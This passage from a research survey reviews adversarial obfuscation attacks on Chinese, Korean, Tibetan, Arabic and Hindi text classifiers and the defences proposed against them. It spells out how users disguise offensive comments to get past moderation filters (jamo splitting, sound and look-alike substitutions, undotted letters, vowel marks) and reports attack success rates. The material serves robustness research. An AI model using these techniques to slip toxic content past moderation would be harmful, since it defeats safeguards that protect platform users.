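| Intern-S1-Pro | 51.9% | 57.6% | 43.3% | 52.5% |

Images raised the scores of seven of the ten models by more than five points on cross-script substitution, but lowered the scores of five by more than five points on split characters. A moderator could run a model with and without images and compare the answers, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. Running both would also double the cost and might produce the false alarms of each.

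Results from images also depend on the font. With the warning in the prompt and both regions altered, changing from a sans-serif to a serif font lowered the Intern models' retention for cross-script substitution from 76.5% to 63.3%. With the added character examples, the same change raised their retention for split characters from 60.9% to 68.7%. In more general tests of models reading rendered text, *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) found that the font changed accuracy by up to 47 points and that a handwriting font lowered it the most. A moderation service can choose the font when it renders a post as an image, but users can also upload pictures of text in any style.

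Images can show altered characters that plain text can't encode. In *Visible Yet Unreadable*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) cut the characters of 100 four-character idioms in half horizontally, vertically or diagonally, and joined pieces of different characters into new shapes. Ten native speakers reportedly read all of them correctly. Nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, restored at most 5.2% of the idioms exactly, even when the prompt explained how the shapes were made. Idioms are fixed phrases, so a reader who recognizes two characters can often supply the others, and people may score lower on ordinary posts. The changes are also far more severe than writing 加 as カロ, and the test included no model newer than 2025. The results still show that accepting images doesn't by itself give a model a person's ability to reassemble broken characters.

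Those models were built mainly to process tokens, with images as an additional input. Some researchers have instead trained Chinese language models only on images of characters. In *Hot-Start Chinese Language Modeling* (2026), a model that received each character as an 8-by-8-pixel image predicted the next character correctly 39.2% of the time, compared with 39.1% for a model with ordinary embeddings. With only the top half of each image, it reached 38.6%. In *One Image, No Tokens* (2026), the model received the whole sequence of characters as a single image. It performed better than a token-based model when up to 10% of the input was hidden, but worse when 20% was.

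Hiding part of the input tests a model differently from replacing it with something misleading. A model that can process a character with half its strokes missing may be well placed to connect 薇 with 微, but an 8 by 8 pixel image could also make it harder to tell 比 from 此 when both are written correctly.

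## Korean: changes to the letters inside syllable blocks

Hangul, the Korean alphabet, groups its letters, called jamo, into square blocks, one per syllable. Every block has an initial consonant and a vowel, and many also have a final consonant. The word 감기 (*gamgi*, "a cold") has two blocks. In 감, the consonant ㄱ (*g*) comes first, the vowel ㅏ (*a*) is to its right, and the final consonant ㅁ (*m*) is underneath. The block 기 has ㄱ and the vowel ㅣ (*i*) but no final consonant.

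The script has 19 initials, 21 vowels and 27 finals. With the option of no final, this allows 19 × 21 × 28 = 11,172 blocks. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, lists them in a fixed order. If i, v and f are the positions of the three letters in their own lists, counting from 0, and f is 0 for a block without a final, the position of the block is

n = (21i + v) × 28 + f

This puts 가 at position 0, 감 at 16 and 검 at 128. A program could work out the letters of any block from its number, but most tokenizers look up whole blocks, or frequent groups of blocks, in a fixed vocabulary. If a writer changes one letter, the model therefore uses a different row of its embedding table, as BERT does when 薇 replaces 微.

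Koreans type one letter per keystroke, so a slip usually changes the letters inside a block. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) distinguish typos that still form valid blocks from typos that leave loose letters. Hitting a neighbouring vowel key turns 감기 into 검기, and missing the final consonant turns it into 가기 ("going"). Both results consist of valid blocks, so the model receives ordinary tokens with the wrong meaning. Pressing keys in the wrong order can produce ㄱㅁㅏ기, which has three loose letters because no block can begin with ㄱㅁ. The model then receives tokens it has rarely seen in training.

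### Using more than the last layer

*Don't be a Fool* (Yu, Choi and Kim, 2024) defines eight changes that users make to get offensive Korean comments past a filter. The changes insert something into a word, copy a letter into a neighbouring block, or split a block into separate letters. The table shows seven of them applied to 쓰레기 같은 ("like rubbish"), with the tokens that a Korean BERT receives. It omits the eighth, which inserts a space.

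| Change | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 쓰레기 같은 | 쓰레기, 같, 은 |
| Insert a symbol | 쓰@레기 같은 | 쓰, @, 레, 기, 같, 은 |
| Insert ㅋ, the written form of laughter | 씈ㅋㅋㅋ레기 같은 | unknown, 같, 은 |
| Copy an initial into the block before it | 쓸레기 같은 | 쓸, 레기, 같, 은 |
| Copy a vowel into an extra block | 쓰레에기 같은 | 쓰, 레, 에, 기, 같, 은 |
| Copy a final into the block after it | 쓰레기 가튼 | 쓰레기, 가, 튼 |
| Detach a final | 쓰레기 가ㅌ은 | 쓰레기, 가, ㅌ, 은 |
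| Decompose a whole block | ㅆㅡ레기 같은 | unknown, 같, 은 |

Korean readers can still understand the phrase, and 가튼 spells 같은 the way they pronounce it. But with every change to 쓰레기, the tokenizer no longer produces the word's token, and two of the changes leave only a single "unknown" token, which carries no information about the word.

A BERT classifier normally uses only the last layer's output for a marker that the tokenizer places before the text. Yu and colleagues reasoned that the early layers stay closer to the tokens themselves, while the last one reflects the offensiveness of the whole comment. They therefore combined the marker's outputs from several layers, which is known as pooling. If hᵢ is the output after layer i and N is the number of layers (12 in BERT), the four variants are:

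| Variant | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|
| Mean | (h₁ + … + h_N) / N |
| Max | For each of the 768 positions in the list, the largest value in any layer |
| Weighted | Σ αᵢhᵢ, where αᵢ = e^wᵢ / Σⱼ e^wⱼ and training adjusts the weights w |
| First-last | h₁ + h_N |

Weighted pooling adds one trainable number per layer, and the others add none. All the weights w start at zero, so each layer initially counts for one twelfth.

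The team combined two collections of online comments, KoLD and K-HATERS, and fine-tuned every model on unaltered text. A program then altered 30%, 60% or 90% of the words in the test comments, with one random change per word. None of the models had trained on these changes, and the closest to one that had is a BERT pretrained on online comments, which contain slang, typing errors and probably some disguised words. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the two classes.

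| Model | Unaltered | 30% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT pretrained on clean text | 78.64 | 75.19 | 67.96 | 62.44 |
| with mean pooling | 79.01 | 75.70 | 68.62 | 63.09 |
| with max pooling | 78.65 | 75.54 | 68.29 | 61.72 |
| with weighted pooling | 79.14 | 75.43 | 69.33 | 64.85 |
| with first-last pooling | 79.21 | 77.02 | 71.21 | 65.49 |
| BERT pretrained on comments | 79.64 | 77.17 | 71.33 | 66.96 |
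| with mean pooling | 79.18 | 75.82 | 70.17 | 66.94 |
| with max pooling | 80.23 | 77.57 | 73.64 | 71.06 |
| with weighted pooling | 79.34 | 76.91 | 71.57 | 68.29 |
| with first-last pooling | 79.12 | 76.79 | 73.28 | 70.66 |

First-last pooling brought the clean-text BERT close to the comment-trained one, except at the highest rate, and added almost no overhead. But it recovered only about a quarter of the loss at 60%. Max pooling was best for the comment-trained model but useless for the clean-text one, so developers would have to test which variant suits their model. On DeBERTaV3, a newer design, no variant gained more than about 0.8 points at any level.

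The explanation is less well supported than the gain. Yu and colleagues also tested weighted pooling that started with high weights on the first and last layers and low weights on the middle ones. This version did slightly worse than plain BERT at every level, though it beat a version with the opposite weights.

Pooling also can't recover information lost in tokenization. With 60% of the words altered, the clean-text BERT scored 70.66 on insertions and 70.29 on copied letters, but only 65.67 on decomposed blocks. First-last pooling raised each score by about two points, and decomposition was still the hardest change.

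### PHISH and MESH: adding the pronunciation

*PHISH in MESH* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) focuses on substitutions based on sound. Its attack program, PHISH, uses a table of jamo that sound alike. The initial consonants ㄱ, ㄲ and ㅋ form one group, and the vowels ㅏ, ㅑ and ㅘ form another. Final consonants are grouped together if Korean pronunciation rules make them sound identical. At the end of a syllable, ㅅ, ㄷ, ㅌ, ㅈ and ㅊ all sound like *t*, so 옷 ("clothes") and the misspelling 옫 sound the same.

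PHISH finds the blocks that contain replaceable letters. It starts with blocks that have at least two such letters, taken in random order, and changes one or two letters in each until it has altered 10%, 20% or 30% of the replaceable blocks. The word 감기 might become 캄기 with one change or 캼기 with two. PHISH never queries the classifier, so it measures resistance to random changes rather than to a targeted attack.

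The defence, MESH, supplies the pronunciation as a second input. An existing program writes out each comment as it sounds, and the model consults this phoneme sequence through cross-attention. Attention computes a weighted average of one set of representations, with weights that depend on how well each matches a query:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of each query. BERT's usual self-attention takes the queries Q, keys K and values V all from the text. MESH's cross-attention takes Q from the text but K and V from the phoneme sequence, which gives each text token information about sounds.

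Kim and colleagues built two versions of MESH. Sequential MESH adds cross-attention after self-attention in every layer. Direct MESH replaces self-attention with cross-attention, so that errors in a damaged token cannot spread directly to other text tokens. The team started both versions from the weights of an existing model and fine-tuned them only on unaltered comments.

The table shows F1 scores averaged over ten training runs. Each cell gives the scores on unaltered comments, on comments with 30% of the replaceable blocks altered by one letter, and on comments with 30% altered by two letters. KcBERT is a BERT model pretrained on online comments.

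| Model | K-HATERS | KoLD |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.8 / 69.5 / 66.3 | 75.1 / 66.4 / 56.6 |
| with direct MESH | 74.2 / 70.2 / 67.6 | 75.9 / 71.6 / 68.9 |
| with sequential MESH | 78.9 / 70.8 / 69.6 | 79.5 / 73.0 / 70.9 |
| RoBERTa | 65.0 / 52.4 / 31.5 | 72.6 / 60.8 / 41.6 |
| with direct MESH | 74.4 / 69.9 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 71.3 / 69.6 |
| with sequential MESH | 74.6 / 70.1 / 67.7 | 75.9 / 71.4 / 69.3 |
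| KcBERT | 76.2 / 73.4 / 70.6 | 77.5 / 72.6 / 69.2 |
| with direct MESH | 76.6 / 73.2 / 71.1 | 77.7 / 73.9 / 72.4 |
| with sequential MESH | 80.8 / 74.9 / 71.6 | 81.4 / 76.2 / 72.7 |

MESH helped most where the original model's accuracy fell sharply. On KoLD with two letters changed per block, sequential MESH led plain BERT by 14 points, and both versions of MESH led plain RoBERTa by about 28. The benefit was much smaller for KcBERT. On K-HATERS, sequential MESH led plain KcBERT by 4.6 points on unaltered comments but by only 1.0 under the heaviest attack. The defended KcBERT was more accurate throughout, but the attack reduced its accuracy more.

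Direct MESH did not always outperform the original models, although Kim and colleagues report that their detectors consistently did. With one letter changed per block on K-HATERS, KcBERT did slightly worse with direct MESH than without it at all three attack levels. The paper also prints two of sequential MESH's drops at a tenth of their size, such as a fall from 79.5 to 73.0 given as 0.65.

The team takes the gain on unaltered comments as a sign that real users already disguise words by sound. That is plausible, but some of the gain may come from the larger network, because sequential MESH adds an attention step to every layer and the team didn't test the same extra steps without phonetic input.

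The rates of unknown tokens better support the use of sound. On K-HATERS, the heaviest attack raised BERT's rate from 0.4% to 34.2% in the written text and from 3.5% to 20.7% in the phoneme sequence. KcBERT's rates were 18.5% in the text and 3.5% in the phonemes, which fits its smaller losses.

### KOMBO: building blocks from letters

MESH needs a pronunciation program, although Korean letters already record most of the sound. The letters also determine the shape of the block, and their shapes are related to their sounds. For example, ㅋ is ㄱ with an extra stroke, and it stands for the same consonant with a puff of air. Chinese models such as ChineseBERT and RoCBert need separate features for sound and shape because 克 and 科 sound alike but look different, while 此 and 比 look alike but sound different. A Korean model that reads individual letters (jamo) gets both kinds of information from one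 small set of units.

A BERT that treats each letter (jamo) as a separate token does much worse on ordinary text than one that reads larger units, probably because single letters mean little and make texts several times longer. *KOMBO* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts with jamo and combines them into blocks before the main part of the model.

KOMBO represents each block by three jamo, with an empty symbol where there is no final. A few small layers first let nearby letters influence one another. The model then follows the order in which Korean writers assemble a block. If I, V and F are the representations of the initial, vowel and final, it adds the first two and merges the final with the result:

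C = AvgPool(Conv([I + V; F]))

The semicolon means that F goes below the sum, as it does in a written block, and the convolution combines the two rows. For 감, the model adds ㄱ and ㅏ, then combines the result with ㅁ. Twelve ordinary BERT layers process the resulting blocks, so the sequence is no longer three times as long as the text in blocks. For tasks that need a prediction for each letter, further layers expand every block back into three jamo.

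The team pretrained KOMBO on 6.2 gigabytes of text, about 46 million sentences, from the Korean Wikipedia and another Korean wiki, Namuwiki. Training ran for a million steps on BERT's two tasks, predicting masked words and judging whether one sentence follows another. The program hid all three letters of a block together, so the model had to learn how they combine. KOMBO has 110 million parameters, the same number as the strongest comparison model, a BERT that splits text into grammatical parts and then into frequent pieces. KOMBO's vocabulary has 170 units, compared with 32,000 for that BERT, and its training took about half as long.

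All the models in the next table are BERT models with the same pretraining, and the scores are averages of three runs. The last three rows show F1 scores on collections of offensive comments.

| Task | Jamo only | Whole blocks | Grammatical pieces | KOMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, exact answers | 55.73 | 55.67 | 66.20 | 77.47 |
| Sentence inference | 64.73 | 72.59 | 73.76 | 73.77 |
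| Sentence similarity | 72.96 | 76.34 | 77.29 | 77.43 |
| Film reviews | 87.78 | 88.89 | 89.40 | 88.70 |
| Paraphrases | 59.09 | 68.70 | 68.14 | 70.88 |
| Offensive or not (BEEP!) | 77.43 | 79.40 | 79.91 | 81.57 |
| Type of abuse (K-MHaS) | 75.13 | 76.45 | 76.58 | 77.48 |
| Target group (KoLD) | 41.95 | 49.12 | 48.91 | 50.42 |

KOMBO beat the jamo-only BERT by 4.1, 2.4 and 8.5 points on the offensive comments, and the best other model by 0.9 to 1.7 points. The team presents this as robustness to offensive language, but nobody altered these comments for the test, so the results can't show how KOMBO handles deliberately disguised text.

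The paper's main result, a 2.11% gain over the model with grammatical pieces, is an average across ten scores. Two of those scores, both from the same reading-comprehension questions, account for 80% of the gain. The two models scored almost the same on sentence inference and similarity.

The typing-error tests are more relevant. A program changed 20% or 40% of the letters in the sentence-inference test, making one kind of error at a time. Each table cell gives accuracy at both rates.

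| Error | Jamo only | Whole blocks | Grammatical pieces | KOMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced letter | 62.6 / 61.4 | 68.4 / 64.6 | 67.6 / 62.1 | 70.8 / 68.1 |
| Added letter | 62.9 / 60.5 | 69.4 / 66.9 | 68.6 / 64.6 | 70.6 / 67.7 |
| Dropped letter | 56.5 / 51.3 | 62.1 / 54.7 | 62.6 / 54.9 | 63.2 / 54.9 |
| Swapped letters | 56.4 / 51.3 | 61.6 / 54.8 | 62.8 / 54.4 | 62.8 / 54.5 |

KOMBO has a clear advantage when letters are replaced, which the team considers the closest to real typing errors. When 검 replaces 감, two of the three letters in the block's representation stay the same. The advantage disappears when letters are dropped or swapped, probably because these errors can break blocks apart. On sentence similarity, KOMBO did worse than the model with grammatical pieces under these two errors, by about five points at the 20% rate.

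Removing the small layers that let neighbouring letters interact lowered KOMBO's average score on three tasks from 75.7 to 59.5, a much larger drop than any other change caused, so assembling isolated letters by rule would have achieved little. The researchers compared KOMBO only with BERT-type models and left text generation for later work.

### KOTOX: training on the disguises themselves

Neither MESH nor KOMBO was trained on altered text. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, created the dataset KOTOX for that purpose. Specialists in Korean studied disguised reviews on sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com and derived 17 rules in five classes:

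| Class | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 한국인 여러분 → 헌쿡인 열어분 | "Fellow Koreans" |
| Appearance | 멍멍이 귀엽다 → 댕댕이 커엽다 | "The doggy is cute" |
| Other scripts or languages | 공부 망했어요 → Gongbu mang했어요 | "My studying went badly" |
| Order and spacing | 오랜만에 외국여행 → 오만랜에 외여국행 | "A trip abroad after a long time" |
| Symbols | Hearts, brackets or emoticons around words | Unchanged |

The second example shows a limit of reading jamo. The blocks 멍 and 댕 look alike as wholes, but a model that compares their letters would find little resemblance because they share only the final ㅇ.

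The team started with an existing collection of 7,555 pairs, each containing a harmless sentence and a toxic one. It kept the 5,160 pairs that all three annotators accepted and dropped the rest for faults such as wrong labels, garbled text or personal names. It then removed very short sentences and kept only one toxic version of each harmless sentence, which left 2,294 pairs. The program altered both sentences of each pair three times, with two, three and four rules, to make 6,882 altered pairs. Of these, 5,505 are for training, 687 for development and 690 for testing. All three numbers are multiples of three, so the team may have kept the three versions of each pair in the same set.

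The team fine-tuned three toxicity classifiers on the unaltered sentences, the altered ones, or both. HateBERT and a version of RoBERTa were originally English classifiers, and XLM-R is multilingual. Each cell shows F1 on the unaltered test sentences, then on the altered ones.

| Fine-tuned on | HateBERT | RoBERTa | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.6 / 36.3 | 33.3 / 33.6 | 79.3 / 56.8 |
| Unaltered text | 76.7 / 65.9 | 91.9 / 70.0 | 95.1 / 53.7 |
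| Altered text | 77.2 / 71.7 | 92.0 / 85.0 | 96.3 / 89.6 |
| Both | 78.4 / 71.3 | 92.7 / 86.9 | 96.2 / 88.1 |

A classifier that flagged every sentence would score 66.7, as on PCR-ToxiCN. After training on unaltered text, none of the classifiers scored much higher than that on disguised sentences, and XLM-R scored lower. Training on altered text raised XLM-R's score on disguised sentences by 36 points without lowering its score on ordinary ones. The harmless sentences are altered too, as in HED-COLD, so the classifiers couldn't succeed by flagging every odd spelling.

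The test sentences follow the same 17 rules as the training sentences, so the result doesn't measure the model's resistance to a perturbation it wasn't trained on. HateBERT's errors were most frequent on symbols (36%) and changes of order or spacing (35%), and least frequent on changes of sound (27%). Each sentence combines at least two rules, so these rates are hard to attribute to a single class.

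KOTOX also trains models to restore the original text. The table gives chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how much the short character sequences in the restored text overlap with those in the original. The first three columns cover harmless KOTOX sentences, and the last covers 144 real reviews that users had disguised.

| Model | Instructions only | Five examples | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, real reviews |
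|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 19.4 | 36.3 | 22.0 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 7.6 | 14.4 | 34.4 | 29.4 |
| Bllossom 8B | 14.1 | 21.1 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.8 | 52.6 | – | – |

Fine-tuning more than doubled the open models' scores. It also helped on the real reviews, raising Qwen2.5 from 11.4 to 22.0 and EXAONE from 5.8 to 29.4. This is the best evidence that the rules resemble what people do, although 144 reviews are a small sample. Three native speakers who restored 500 test sentences averaged 82.1, so most of the altered text was still readable. GPT-4.1, with five examples and no fine-tuning, scored about 30 points lower than they did.

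Lee and colleagues also asked models to restore a toxic sentence and rewrite it politely in one step. With five examples in the prompt, the three open models and GPT-4.1 produced more toxic output than with instructions alone, according to an automatic toxicity score. They recovered the insults better but often failed to soften them. Fine-tuning lowered the score of all three open models, and Qwen2.5's fell from 9.9 to 4.4.

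### Typing errors in large language models

Lee and Lee tested how four newer models with up to 7.8 billion parameters handle ordinary typing errors. Three come from Korean companies (A.X 3.1 Light and two sizes of EXAONE 3.5), and the fourth is Qwen3-4B. They used KMMLU, a set of 35,030 four-choice questions from Korean examinations. A program replaced, dropped, repeated or reordered letters in 5% to 25% of the blocks in each question and left the answer choices unchanged. A fifth type of change deleted spaces.

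Accuracy fell steadily as the errors increased, by up to 10.0 points for the larger EXAONE and 7.0 for Qwen3-4B. Deleting spaces barely affected accuracy. The larger EXAONE lost more accuracy than the 2.4-billion-parameter version when letters changed places, so the larger model wasn't always more robust. This comparison covers only two sizes of one model, both small by current standards.

KoGEC, a Korean grammar corrector, repaired simple cases of loose letters but left valid syllable blocks unchanged, even when they formed the wrong word. In a question about stock dividends, it kept 서명 ("signature") where the original had 설명 ("description"). It also turned a badly damaged question about "accounting information" into a fluent one about "information", dropping the reference to accounting.

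Lee and Lee then looked for a trace of the errors inside the models. For each layer l, they compared the average internal representations μ of clean and altered questions with the spread Σ within each group:

J(l) = ‖μ_altered − μ_clean‖² / (tr Σ_clean + tr Σ_altered)

Here tr Σ is the total variance of a group. In the layer with the highest J, they trained a probe to tell clean from altered questions. They trained it on three of the four types of letter error and tested it on the fourth, using different questions for training and testing. The average AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random altered question as more likely to be altered than a random clean one, ranged from 0.905 to 0.943 across the four models. Guessing would give 0.5.

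Lee and Lee's defence uses the probe to decide when the model should reason step by step. If the probe detects a likely error, the model reasons before answering, and otherwise it answers directly. Lee and Lee report that this preserves a substantial part of the accuracy gained from reasoning on every question, with a fraction of the computation. For all four models, the probe was least reliable when a final consonant was missing, as in 가기 for 감기, because the result is still a correctly formed word.

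## Tibetan and other non-Latin scripts

Tibetan writing, like Korean, builds two-dimensional syllables out of letters. It has 30 consonant letters and four vowel signs. Each syllable has a root consonant, and other letters can appear before, above, below and after it. In བསྒྲིགས (*bsgrigs*, "arranged"), the root is ག (*g*). It has ས (*s*) above it and ར (*r*) below it, and the sign for *i* goes on top of the stack. བ (*b*) comes before the stack, and ག (*g*) and ས (*s*) come after it. A small mark called a tsheg (་) separates syllables, but nothing shows where words end.

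Many Tibetan syllables look alike because several consonants have nearly the same outline, such as ང (*nga*, "I") and ད (*da*, "now"), and the vowel signs take up little of a syllable's area. མི (*mi*, "person") and མེ (*me*, "fire") differ only in the small mark on top. A long syllable like བསྒྲིགས has seven places where such a change could occur.

### TSAttacker: substitutes with similar embeddings

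*Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (Cao, Dawa and colleagues, 2024) introduces TSAttacker, a program that replaces whole syllables regardless of their shape. It chooses from 7,652 syllables with existing embeddings and accepts any whose embedding lies within 45 degrees of the original's. Syllables have similar embeddings when they appear in similar contexts, so a substitute may look quite different from the original and change the meaning.

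For each syllable i, the program finds the substitute that lowers the classifier's confidence most and records that fall as ΔPᵢ. It also replaces the syllable with an "unknown" token and records the fall as Sᵢ. It then works through the text in order of the score

Hᵢ = (e^Sᵢ / Σⱼ e^Sⱼ) × ΔPᵢ

until the predicted label changes. PWWS uses the same formula. The first factor has a modest effect, since a syllable with S = 0.5 counts only 1.65 times as much as one with S = 0.

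The team fine-tuned two sizes of CINO, a model pretrained on several of China's minority languages, for three tasks. The table shows the results for the six classifiers.

| Task (average length) | CINO size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Predictions changed | Syllables replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News titles, 12 topics (16 syllables) | Base | 67.3% | 30.9% | 76.1% | 1.6 |
| | Large | 68.5% | 34.2% | 74.9% | 1.7 |
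| News articles, 12 topics (689) | Base | 75.8% | 37.2% | 71.2% | 39.2 |
| | Large | 75.0% | 42.2% | 67.0% | 42.0 |
| Positive or negative (28) | Base | 74.3% | 51.9% | 63.8% | 2.9 |
| | Large | 77.6% | 51.0% | 65.7% | 2.7 |

The attack changed most predictions, but accuracy fell much less, especially on the sentiment task. The figures would be consistent with the team also attacking texts that the model had misclassified, because with only two classes, changing a wrong answer makes it right. If so, 43.1% of all texts went from right to wrong for the base model, and 20.7% went from wrong to right. The attack would then have succeeded on 58% of the texts the model had classified correctly, leaving only 31% of the whole set correct both before and after the attack, a worse result than the 51.9% accuracy suggests.

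The larger model was not consistently more robust. Nobody rated the altered texts for readability, so some of the changed predictions may have been reasonable responses to a changed meaning.

The team also found that the tsheg affects accuracy. The public news collection had spaces instead of tshegs. Fine-tuning the large model on titles with the tshegs restored raised its accuracy on held-out titles from 67.9% to 70.4%.

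### TSCheater and AdvTS: syllables that look alike

Cao, Gesang and colleagues (2024), in *TSCheater*, turned to visual similarity. They drew 18,833 syllables as white text on black images of equal size and compared every pair, about 177 million in all. If T′ and I′ are the brightness of matching pixels in two images, each measured from its own image's average, the similarity is

R = Σ T′I′ / √(Σ T′² × Σ I′²)

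Identical images score 1. The attack takes substitutes that score above 0.8 from the resulting database, TSVSDB. When TSCheater replaces whole words, the product of a word's syllable scores must exceed 0.8, so two syllables scoring 0.9 each would qualify, at 0.81.

The images all begin at the top left corner, so a letter added at the front of a syllable shifts everything after it and lowers the score. The database may therefore miss some pairs that a reader would find similar.

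The team fine-tuned Tibetan-BERT and three sizes of CINO on the titles and on the sentiment texts, then attacked the eight resulting classifiers. It compared TSCheater with TSAttacker and with TSTricker, an attack that takes its substitutes from masked-word models. The table gives averages over the four classifiers for each task. The last column gives the number of altered texts that human raters accepted.

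| Attack | Fall in accuracy: titles | Fall in accuracy: sentiment | Letters changed: titles | Letters changed: sentiment | Texts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAttacker | 35.2 points | 21.8 points | 5.3 | 7.6 | 167 |
| TSTricker, syllables | 54.1 | 42.9 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 29 |
| TSTricker, words | 53.9 | 40.6 | 12.1 | 16.1 | 20 |
| TSCheater, syllables | 53.5 | 38.2 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 162 |
| TSCheater, words | 54.6 | 38.5 | 3.8 | 8.8 | 215 |

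TSCheater's syllable version lowered accuracy on title classification about as much as TSTricker did, while changing less than half as many letters. The TSCheater abstract also claims that it is the more effective attack, but TSTricker lowered accuracy more on six of the eight classifiers, including all four for sentiment.

Cao and colleagues assume that syllables that look alike have similar meanings. This is false in general, as "person" and "fire" show, but the assumption is safer for human readers, who can often recognize the intended syllable from context. The team tested this more directly by having people rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, altered texts that had fooled Tibetan-BERT. It kept the 593 texts that scored 4 or 5 as a benchmark called AdvTS.

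TSTricker contributed only 49 of these texts despite its strong attack results. TSCheater's lead over TSAttacker is less clear, because it comes entirely from the word version. Before the rating, the team also removed texts with less than 10% of their letters changed. If the paper describes this filter correctly, it would have excluded many of TSCheater's subtlest changes. The team doesn't report how many texts were rated, so acceptance rates can't be calculated from the counts.

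The three CINO models correctly classified 48% to 54% of the AdvTS titles and 61% to 63% of the sentiment texts. There are no scores for the same texts before alteration, so it is hard to tell how much the changes lowered accuracy.

Neither Tibetan project trained a defence. Cao, Dawa and colleagues suggested collecting more Tibetan text, because Tibetan models have far less training data than Chinese or English ones. Cao and colleagues also expect TSCheater to work on other scripts that write vowels as marks on consonants, such as Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. They give examples in Hindi and Bengali but ran no attacks in those languages.

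### Arabic without its dots

Arabic has 28 letters but only 19 basic shapes, and dots distinguish letters that share a shape. At the beginning or in the middle of a word, the letters for *b*, *t*, *th*, *n* and *y* differ only in the number and position of their dots. Early manuscripts had no dots, so readers relied on context. Social media users have revived this way of writing to get posts past content filters.

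In *Supporting Undotted Arabic with Pre-trained Language Models*, Rom and Bar (2021) tested CAMeLBERT, an Arabic BERT trained on ordinary text, on text with all the dots removed. Many undotted letters were missing from the model's vocabulary, so the tokenizer turned them into "unknown" tokens. The F1 score fell from 70.55 to 44.86 for sentiment and from 81.39 to 9.16 for finding names.

They tried three remedies without retraining the language model:

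| Method | Sentiment | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 70.55 | 81.39 |
| Undotted text, no remedy | 44.86 | 9.16 |
| Remove the dots from the vocabulary | 64.50 | 72.85 |
| Add undotted spellings to the vocabulary | 65.03 | 71.68 |
| Restore the dots first | 68.27 | 67.97 |

Removing the dots from the vocabulary makes 5,852 of its 30,000 entries identical to others. For example, نجار ("carpenter") and بحار ("seas") both become ٮحار. Like the pinyin tokenizer without an index, this method loses some distinctions between words in order to treat dotted and undotted spellings the same. The alternative keeps every dotted entry and gives its undotted spelling the same number, so ordinary text still produces the same tokens. It may work less well when a writer removes only some of a word's dots, since the vocabulary contains no partly dotted spellings.

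The restorer is a translation model that Rom and Bar trained on ten million tweets paired with undotted copies. It did best on sentiment analysis and worst on recognizing names. Rom and Bar suggest that it sometimes writes words that don't belong in the sentence, which does more harm when the task is to label each word. A program removed every dot from the test texts, and the study did not measure how well people could read them.

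Missing dots need not be a problem for a model trained on undotted text. In *Character Iconicity vs. Arbitrariness*, Alomari, Ahmad and Al-shaibani (2026) compared dotted and undotted Arabic with versions that assigned the letters arbitrarily, but consistently, to the same 19 shapes. They conclude that language models depend more on stable patterns in how letters occur than on which letters look alike. If so, the damage in Rom and Bar's test would come mainly from the change in spelling between training and use.

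A large model can also recover many missing dots from context. Judeo-Arabic is Arabic written in Hebrew letters, with dots marking some of the extra sounds. In *A Tale of Two Scripts* (2025), GPT-4o converted 90.4% of Judeo-Arabic words to Arabic script correctly with the dots and 86.4% without them. The overall drop is small because only about one word in six had a dot. On those words, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 72.1%, and it was only 31.5% on words that had lost several dots.

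### Vowel marks and look-alike letters in Arabic

Arabic writers normally leave out short vowels but can add them as small marks above or below the letters. The marks make a word easier to read aloud, but computers store them as separate characters, which can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, attacked five BERT-type models that they had fine-tuned to label tweets as positive or negative. One attack added vowel marks, another swapped letters that differ by a dot, such as ج, ح and خ, and a third changed spellings to imitate another dialect. They then used adversarial training as a defence. Each cell shows accuracy under attack before and after that training.

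| Model | Unaltered | Vowel marks | Look-alike letters | Dialect spellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 2% / 22.6% | 0% / 20.9% | 91% / 92.9% |
| CAMeLBERT | 95% | 15% / 30.4% | 17% / 33.9% | 64% / 78.1% |
| mBERT | 87% | 45% / 55.7% | 48% / 57.4% | 65% / 80.4% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 65% / 73.0% | 73% / 79.1% | 80% / 88.4% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 94% / 95.7% | 86% / 89.6% | 97% / 98.8% |

The pretraining text seems to have mattered more than the defence. MARBERT and XLM-T, the models most robust to vowel marks and look-alike characters, were both pretrained on many tweets. XLM-T withstood the vowel marks on 65% of texts with no defence, compared with 22.6% for AraBERT after adversarial training. The Korean BERT pretrained on online comments had a similar advantage, although the five Arabic models also differ in other ways.

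Adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered text by one or two points and lengthened training by 25% to 40%. The paper reports gains only against the kinds of attack used in training.

The vowel-mark attack would be easy to stop. The original tweets had no marks, so deleting every mark before classification would restore them exactly. Alajmi and colleagues report no test of this defense. The look-alike letter attack is harder to undo because each substitute is an ordinary letter, but it is also less realistic here. On average it changed more than 30% of the text for every model except mBERT, well above the usual 20% cap, and the team reports no human ratings.

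### Typing errors in Hindi, Bengali and other languages

In Devanagari, a vowel after a consonant is usually written as a sign attached to it, and consecutive consonants can merge into one shape. The word स्कूल ("school", *skūl*) contains a merged *sk* and a sign for *ū*. The misspelling सकउल separates the *s* from the *k* and writes the vowel as a separate letter. Training on English spelling errors gives a model no practice with errors like these.

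Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022), in *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, collected real errors from Wikipedia's edit histories. For each language, they built a dictionary that pairs corrected words with their earlier misspellings, then inserted the misspellings into test sentences according to how often they occurred. Language experts judged whether the results looked realistic. They altered about 5% of the words in the Hindi sentences.

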